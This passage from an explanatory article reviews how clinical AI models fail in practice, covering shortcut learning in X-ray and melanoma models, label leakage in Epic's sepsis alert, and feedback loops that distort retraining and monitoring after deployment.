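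The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when the researchers tested each training hospital separately. The mixed score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. AUROC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in nearly three quarters of the possible pairs in the mixed test set, the ill patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model that could tell the hospitals apart would rank all those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

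A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut greatly improved the model's results in the usual test, on patients from the training hospitals, but made it worse for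 patients elsewhere.

A model trained only on one hospital's patients can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was in inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could use the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images by hand.

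These were research models, built for a simulated screening task. Researchers found the fault, and no clinician had been in a position to.

### Chest drains and skin markings

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a research model trained on the NIH's public X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

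The model had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The paper does not mention any hospital using this model.

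Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for unlabelled subgroups on which a model may do badly. They tried three ways of finding these subgroups. One is to list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label them all in the test set. For a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, this showed that sensitivity was 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures. This method is slow and misses any subtype that the person writing the list didn't think of. Another is to look through the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the collapsed lungs. This can find subtypes that nobody listed, but only if the person reviewing the errors spots a pattern.

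They also used software to group test images that the model treated as similar, then compared the groups' error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, which would have been a strong hint that the model was relying on the drains. The same method found no useful groups in a collection of limb X-rays.

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues also found a shortcut in a commercial melanoma program when they tested it on moles with surgical skin markings beside them. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later paper about a different model, describes this kind of failure, in which the markings moved several benign moles up to a more serious classification and specificity dropped significantly. A plausible reason is that doctors tend to outline the moles that worry them,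 so pen marks and melanoma often appear together in training images. Marking habits also vary between clinical settings, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The same program could give many more false alarms at a clinic that marks moles before photographing them than at one that marks them afterwards.

Researchers, not clinicians, again found the fault, although the program was already on sale to clinicians. A dermatologist who photographs each mole only once, with or without a mark, doesn't have the two images whose comparison reveals the problem.

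### COVID-19 models and the limits of external validation

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Most had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled a dataset the same way, with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left-right marker, would therefore predict COVID-19 perfectly in this dataset.

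The resulting models did well on unseen images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers found the same gap with simpler models, so excess complexity did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so infected patients with normal lungs did not explain it either.

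The researchers then edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's prediction for each image shifted towards the diagnosis of the X-ray its new marker came from. The shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two collections had been in different positions.

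DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If the disease is more common in men at all of these hospitals, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The half of the performance that survived in Spain was therefore not all due to signs of disease, and the researchers concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

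These were again research models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and that shortcuts were a major reason. The paper offers software to check a collection of X-rays before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes another such check, in which a network tries to separate positive from negative cases using only a feature like sharpness or contrast. The network succeeded on COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on features that weren't tested.

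### Failures with no label

Recent audits have concentrated on failures in unlabeled groups of patients. Hospitals usually break down results by recorded categories such as age and sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a model fails may not match these categories, and proposes a method for finding those groups when patient information is missing.

Clustering images by how the model represents them, as in the chest-drain study, can also miss errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance differences between images, such as small variations in how a machine captured them. Those differences can still cause errors, but the network's internal representation may not contain enough information about them to separate the affected images. This is a concern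 in cases like the mammography upgrade described by the Royal College of Radiologists, which tripled the share of women marked for recall without any change in the patients' ages or histories.

An auditor can also run the older tests on a language model that reads images, because the tests require only the model's inputs and outputs. These models usually return text, so the auditor first has to decide which answers count as positive.

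### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The best-documented fault in a diagnostic model in hospital use is in the Epic sepsis alert. The first version, which Epic released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a formula that calculates a score by adding up weighted items from the patient's record. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

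In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched off the alerts because nurses were reporting that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, describe this as drift, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis from what it was in the training data.

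Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems and confirmed what the nurses had said about the volume. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the hospitals had a third fewer patients, but the model flagged 1,363 of them, or 21%.

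Neither publication measured whether the alerts had become less accurate, and they may not have. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. Earlier research had found that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it did other patients. The hospital still had good reason to switch off alerts that its staff could no longer handle.

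The model also had faults that predate the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and at a threshold of 6 it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

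Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between this and the Michigan team's result to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

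Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team. It said a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

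The company also said that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that it would probably have identified 183 who might otherwise have been missed. These were septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them earlier could have been very valuable, but clinicians would have had to assess about 38 patients for each of the 183, because the model flagged 6,971 stays.

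### A score that follows the doctor's orders

An alert is most useful if it arrives before the doctor suspects sepsis. A feverish patient might have a risk score of 3 at noon. At two o'clock the doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its next score is 8, which triggers an alert. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary audit counts the alert as a correct early prediction, although the doctor had already acted.

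Researchers call this problem *label leakage* because information about the answer leaks into the model's inputs. Epic's way of dating sepsis probably made it worse. If onset is defined as the moment when clinicians intervene, signs that they are about to intervene are excellent predictors of onset.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had acted. They assessed the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each time, they used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, which they moved progressively earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), or the time the patient met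 the criteria for sepsis, whichever came first.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before clinicians began to test or treat | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model predicted sepsis no better than chance before clinicians acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed a relevant order before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so this weakness affects most patients with sepsis.

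Leakage explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay the record contains less data of every kind, which makes prediction harder for any model. To measure this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened without leakage, and the rest is consistent with its reliance on orders. The comparison model's 0.51 also suggests that predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it is very difficult with these data.

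Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. A model could conceivably do that without detecting anything before clinicians do. If one doctor orders a culture and nobody follows it up, an alert might still prompt the nurse or the pharmacist to act sooner. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

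### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, the organ-function definition described earlier. Its inputs still include medication records, so only testing can show whether its predictions still depend on doctors' orders.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In May 2025, two and a half years after its release, 125 organisations were running the first version and 78 the second. Michigan had switched the first version off, but later resumed using it. In their 2026 study of the second version, Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems used the original for live alerts until they replaced it. Michigan replaced it in November 2024, three years after the external validation from its own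 hospital was published.

The same study repeated the test on the new model, counting only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The model's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at the four health systems, at most 0.03 lower than without that restriction. When it flagged a septic patient before the clinicians did, the median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed much of the fault. However, the figures leave out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was ready, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

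*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a silent trial covering 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions the researchers used. Sepsis occurred in 1.2% of visits under the definition that gave 0.94 and in 2.9% under Sepsis-3. A vendor and a critic could each use a standard definition and report AUROCs that differ by 0.09 for the same scores.

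The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. As with the pneumonia models, much of the overall figure came from easy comparisons between very different groups. The overall AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order, a much bigger drop than at the four health systems.

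Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the usual practice of evaluating a model on each patient's highest score. Clinicians see a new score every 15 minutes and have to decide each time whether to act. On 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 by the usual method, with about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

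Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, and the mute that follows can block a later, correct alert. However, Tufts used the version without local tuning. Mass General Brigham's tuned version reached an AUROC of 0.84 over a similar eight-hour horizon, so the Tufts figures may not apply well to hospitals that have tuned the model.

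Even a model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly could warn clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the official onset. The median warning at Tufts came two hours before onset.

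### From errors to harm

An audit can establish that a fault exists and how large it is in the records examined, but usually not how many patients it harmed. The Epic model missed 1,709 sepsis cases at Michigan, but clinicians were looking for sepsis themselves and mostly acted before the criteria were met. Some of those patients might have received antibiotics sooner with a better alert, but the records don't show which ones. False alerts can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take time from other patients, and an audit counts the alerts without measuring these effects. It can also count a helpful alert as false if the alert prompted treatment that prevented sepsis.

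To measure the alert's harm or benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients treated with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial. Wong and colleagues note that their 2026 study was not designed to show whether the new model affects deaths. For the melanoma program, someone would need to count the harmless moles that doctors removed because of a pen mark.

### Why bedside users did not report these faults sooner

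When the share of patients with alerts suddenly doubled at Michigan, nurses reported the fault and the hospital acted within weeks. The faults found in the later audits were much harder to see from a ward.

One reason, as with scans, is that misses are harder to notice than false alarms. Each clinician also sees too few alerts to judge their accuracy. If a nurse sees fifty alerts in a year and 12% are correct, the average would be six correct alerts, but anything from two to ten could easily occur by chance. The nurse could not reliably tell this model from one whose alerts were correct twice as often.

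Clinicians also knew little about how the model worked. Epic said its customers had complete transparency, but its customers are hospitals, and a nurse who receives an alert may not know that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input.

Leakage is especially hard to notice because it makes a model's predictions match its users' judgment. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to look for mismatches between the two. This is sensible advice for a problem like the one in April 2020, but a score that rises after a doctor orders antibiotics will tend to confirm what the doctor already thinks. The chest-drain model would have been similarly reassuring, since it did best on patients whose diagnosis the ward staff already knew.

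Asking clinicians to be more vigilant is therefore unlikely to uncover this kind of fault. A hospital can look for it by discarding every score that came after the first relevant order and checking the accuracy of the rest. Electronic records already store the time of each order, so a hospital that keeps its model's past scores could run this test on its own patients before deciding whether to keep the alert.

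## Theory and simulation: corrections drawn from biased records

Once a hospital starts using a model, the hospital's records begin to reflect the model's effects on clinicians' readings and patients' treatment. A manufacturer correcting the model would normally retrain it on those records. Each record supplies a *label*, the answer the model learns from, such as "bleed" or "no bleed".

A model can distort its own labels in two main ways. It can sway the clinician's reading, which then becomes the label and makes the model look better than it is. It can also prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, so that a correct warning looks false and the model looks worse than it is.

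### When the AI's output becomes the diagnosis

Suppose 100 patients have a disease. The AI flags 80 of them, and clinicians confirm all 80 and find 10 of the 20 that the AI missed. The record then includes only 90 diseased patients, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 80/90, or 89%, instead of 80%. The Royal College's audit of collapsed lungs has the same limitation. Retraining on such a record makes the problem worse, because the new version learns from 10 diseased patients labelled as healthy.

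The model got all ten of those patients wrong, so the labels contain the same mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer builds a better version that finds five of them. Measured against the record, its sensitivity is still 89%, and the five patients it correctly finds count as additional false alarms. The manufacturer would conclude that the new version was slightly worse.

The size of the error depends on how many of the AI's misses the clinicians catch:

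| Share of the AI's 20 misses that clinicians catch | Diseased patients on record | Measured sensitivity | Diseased patients labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 80% | 0 |
| 75% | 95 | 84% | 5 |
| 50% | 90 | 89% | 10 |
| 0% | 80 | 100% | 20 |

If clinicians would catch 75% of the AI's misses without its help but catch only 50% when using it, automation bias raises the AI's measured sensitivity by five points. At a hospital where nobody questioned the AI, its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

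The risk is greatest when the diagnosis is partly a matter of judgment. The review *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. The people assessing patients for delirium had to work without seeing the model's predictions, because the predictions could have biased them.

### When a correct warning looks false

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performative predictions, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will be readmitted to hospital, which prompts follow-up that prevents the readmission.

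Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without further treatment. Clinicians respond, and treatment halves that number to 25. The alert's precision, the share of its warnings that come true, appears to be 25% instead of 50%. If another 50 patients deteriorate without an alert, its sensitivity appears to be 33% (25 of 75 cases) instead of 50% (50 of 100).

A version retrained on these records would learn that such patients have a 25% risk. That is correct for patients who receive an alert and treatment, but a clinician deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 50%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 40%, the new version will not flag these patients. Without the extra treatment, their rate of deterioration will return to 50%.

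*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) makes the general argument that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that saw precision fall might suspect drift and ask for retraining, which could be the wrong response.

This problem mostly affects models that predict future events. Later treatment can't change whether a patient had a bleed at the time of the scan. The labels for a bleed detector are more at risk from clinicians' readings being swayed by its output.

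### When a wrong warning comes true

A prediction can also lead clinicians to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on older records estimates the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose estimated chance is below 10%. The patient dies without it, and the record makes the prediction look correct. Because the hospital denies ECMO to all such patients, their recorded survival gets worse, and a model retrained on those records will predict even lower survival.

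Ordinary accuracy checks would not reveal this harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues showed mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients and still rank patients well after deployment. They also showed that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after deployment, because its use has not changed the outcomes. In the alert example, the model's 50% prediction stops matching the record because the alert helps patients. A hospital that requires such a model to stay calibrated is in effect requiring it to have no effect on outcomes.

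### Retraining on false alarms

In a simulation, researchers start with records whose labels they treat as true, change some of them as a deployed model might, and measure how much worse the retrained model gets.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained models on the earliest years to predict death, then updated them year by year. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's label to "died", assuming the clinician would have switched the patient to palliative care.

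Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated, but with the feedback it did worse. When clinicians always trusted the model, its false-positive rate (the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die) rose with each update.

In one test with a logistic regression, AUROC stayed stable while the false-positive rate climbed. The updates raised the predicted risk of many patients but left their order roughly the same, and AUROC depends only on the order. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed that the model wrongly predicted death for more and more patients who could have survived.

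The updating method strongly affected how fast models deteriorated. They deteriorated fastest when each update used only the latest records, and more slowly when updates also included the original training data. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended refitting on the past year alone because this adapted fastest to a change of record system, but it was one of the worst options when there was feedback.

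Sceptical clinicians slowed the decline considerably. The researchers also tried reducing clinicians' trust as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a second, whose errors did not show up on the data used to set the level of trust.

Two years later, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for design choices that would slow the process. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm is recorded as a positive label. If 1% of 10,000 patients have the outcome and the model raises false alarms for 1% of the rest, the record gains 99 false cases in addition to the 100 real ones.

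A threshold chosen for the best initial score gave a false-positive rate of 19%, but a more cautious threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave a better model in the long run. At a false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much more than a simple logistic regression because they could learn the false labels in detail. At 10%, the two kinds of model showed no clear difference.

The most encouraging result was that a model held up considerably better when clinicians corrected half of its false alarms than when a stricter threshold halved them. The researchers simulated clinicians who chose which false alarms to correct at random, and both models put about the same number of false labels into the first update. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while the simulated clinicians also caught some of the confident ones. Real clinicians may be less likely to question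 a confident prediction, which would reduce this advantage.

Software was poor at finding the false labels afterwards. The researchers tested three methods on two non-medical datasets, and on one dataset none of the methods did better than chance. Mistakes copied from a model follow a consistent pattern, so they don't stand out from similar cases the way random labelling mistakes tend to.

### Retraining on prevented deaths

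In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the opposite problem, in which correct warnings save patients. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston and varied the *effective intervention rate*, the share of correct warnings that clinicians followed and that prevented the outcome. At a rate of 5%, for example, they changed the label of one in twenty correctly flagged patients from "died" to "survived". They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of cases and tried three scenarios.

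*Retraining one model.* A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

A hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trains a second model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the second model learns from records changed by the use of the first. Its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than that of a model trained on unaltered records.

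When two models run at once and clinicians act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. This reduced the share of predictions that were both valid and correct by 1% to 28%.

The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) reports that, with an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining reduced the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance stabilised after two or three rounds of retraining. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the alert example.

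*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that an editorial published with the study compared its findings to the collapse of language models trained repeatedly on their own output. The comparison fits the Boston simulations better, because the model's errors became its labels there, whereas most of the damage in Vaid's retraining scenario was assumed to come from the model's correct predictions.

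### Which assumptions drive the decline

The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is probably a poor guide to what a hospital should expect, because it comes from a period when even the unaffected model did badly. Averaged over all the rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48.

The preprint's simulation also included neglect, assuming that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die because they received less attention. Low-risk patients are numerous, so even 1% matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. An effective intervention rate of 5% prevents four or five of those deaths, while neglect at a specificity of 0.44 causes about four deaths among patients who would have survived. The model then has to catch 90% of the patients who die, including some who looked healthy, which requires a very low threshold and produces many false alarms.

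Neglect could therefore account for much of the decline at low intervention rates. The results are consistent with this, since average specificity fell by 0.12 between no deployment and an effective intervention rate of 5%, but only from 0.48 to 0.41 when that rate rose tenfold to 50%. Patients may well suffer from this kind of neglect, but the 1% figure is an assumption.

The results of the Boston simulations depend most on how often a false alarm becomes a label. Adam and colleagues describe the 2020 study as a worst-case analysis, and few hospitals would move a patient to palliative care because of a score alone. Radiologists also usually dismiss a false alarm for a bleed when they look at the scan.

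Both groups also assume that the manufacturer retrains on routine records and releases the result. A manufacturer working under a change control plan should test the new version against a reference standard before releasing it. If expert readers set that standard without seeing the AI's output, readings swayed by the AI cannot distort it. Expert readers can't correct for prevented outcomes, though, because nobody can tell from a chart whether a patient who recovered would have deteriorated without treatment.

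### Whether any hospital has seen it

No hospital appears to have published a case in which retraining on affected records demonstrably made a model worse. This is weak reassurance, because manufacturers have reported retraining few devices. A silent trial can't reveal the problem either, because clinicians never see its predictions.

The closest hospital evidence comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which ward patients will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed.

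From these observations, the researchers judged that CHARTwatch most closely matched a scenario in which about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. In their simulations, each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over repeated retraining. This effect is much smaller than the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 in Vaid's preprint, even though this study assumed twice the intervention rate. The alerts were real, but the retraining was simulated, and the figures come from one model at one hospital.

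The Epic sepsis model may offer a real-world test. The four health systems that tuned its second version on their own records had been using the first version for live alerts. If the tuning records came from that period, they reflect any effect those alerts had on treatment. The systems could tune the second version again on records from before the first went live, then compare the two results.

### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

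The same distortions affect monitoring, even if nobody retrains the model. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2020 that hospitals watch for a significant rise in measured sensitivity after a model goes live, because this may mean the model's errors are becoming labels. In the first worked example, sensitivity appears to rise from 80% to 89%. But prevented outcomes lower measured sensitivity, so a hospital with both problems might see no change.

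Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have established ways to validate a performative model but agree much less on what to monitor. One simple option is to follow only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) examine this option in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*.

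The records are biased because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose a model gives a group of surgical patients a 60% risk of nausea, and an anaesthetist gives preventive drugs to those who seem most likely to need them. Only 40% of the untreated patients develop nausea. The model appears to overestimate the risk, although it may have been right about the group as a whole. If the anaesthetist later trusts the model more and treats more people, the rate among untreated patients will change even though the model has not.

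Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still be valid if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. It can also be valid if this choice is biased, as long as the bias stays constant over time. Their method compares predictions with outcomes among similar patients, adds up the discrepancies and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the alarm, and tried the method on a model of nausea after surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic.

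### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for swayed readings is to have an independent expert re-read a random sample of the cases on which the AI and the clinician agreed. Most of the work is in re-reading the cases they agreed were healthy. If one in every 940 unflagged scans is a miss, as in the earlier example, a department that re-reads 940 of them at five minutes each will spend 78 hours and still have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses. The department can do better by re-reading a larger share of the unflagged scans with relatively high AI scores, as long as it still samples some of the others and weights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

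Clinicians can also read a sample of cases without the AI. In 2022, Adam and colleagues proposed that, for a random fraction of patients, clinicians record their opinion before they see the AI's prediction and again immediately afterwards. This shows how often the AI changes their minds, and the manufacturer can leave unreliable cases out of retraining. Patients still benefit from the AI a few minutes later. The method takes extra time, and it cannot find a case that the clinician would have missed anyway.

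A cheaper measure is to log whether the clinician saw the AI's output and acted on it. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this because most other remedies depend on it. A log alone doesn't repair the labels, though. When they gave the model an extra input showing whether clinicians had acted on an earlier prediction, it relied too heavily on that input and did worse on new patients. They also tried leaving patients whose clinicians had acted on a prediction out of the training data. This leaves fewer severely ill patients to learn from, and without accurate logs the manufacturer might have to remove everyone the model flagged.

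The choice of which patients to remove also matters. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate might help. In the alert example, however, doing so would remove 75 of the 100 patients and leave only the 25 who deteriorated. A model trained on those 25 could greatly overestimate the risk.

*Causal adjustment* tries to estimate what would have happened without the AI or the treatment. One approach is weighting. If a quarter of the patients with certain characteristics went untreated, each untreated patient can count four times, to represent the similar patients who were treated as well. Lenert and colleagues recommend modeling the treatment along with the outcome. Both approaches need good records of who received what treatment and why, and they can mislead if the clinician acted on something the record doesn't contain, such as how ill the patient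 looked. Weighting fails completely if every patient of some kind received treatment.

Withholding some alerts at random avoids this problem. Suppose the hospital withholds 20 of the 100 alerts in the example, and about 10 of those 20 patients deteriorate, compared with about 20 of the 80 whose alerts went through. The hospital can then estimate both the untreated risk (50%) and the benefit of the alert.

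The ethical objection is that about five patients deteriorate who would have been fine if the hospital had sent every alert. The usual reply is that nobody knows this in advance. The alert might not help, and it might do harm by causing unnecessary treatment or taking staff away from other patients. Patients without an alert still receive ordinary care, which is all any patient received before the hospital bought the model. Without a comparison group, the hospital might keep a useless alert for years, or make a good one worse by retraining it.

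This reply is convincing for a new alert with little evidence behind it, but weaker as evidence of benefit builds up. Once the benefit is clear, an ethics committee could reasonably require the hospital to stop withholding alerts, or to withhold them only for patients just above the threshold, where the case for treatment is least certain. In 2020, Adam and colleagues raised the more practical objection that clinics would not accept randomisation, because clinicians would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently.

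Withholding only a few alerts also gives an imprecise estimate of risk. With 20 withheld alerts and a true risk of 50%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A hospital unwilling to withhold any alerts can compare patients just below the threshold with those just above it, who are similarly ill but do get an alert. This adds no risk for patients, but it shows the alert's effect only on borderline cases.

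## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Hospital records rarely show how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, so researchers measure this in experiments. They choose cases with known diagnoses and control the AI advice that clinicians see. Clinicians read some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, and the researchers compare the clinicians' accuracy across the three conditions.

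Correction matters most when the AI is wrong and the clinician would have been right without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of these cases in which the clinician stays right *relative self-reliance*. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the clinician adopts the AI's answer, out of those in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. A clinician who always ignored the AI would score 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance, and one who always copied it would score the reverse.

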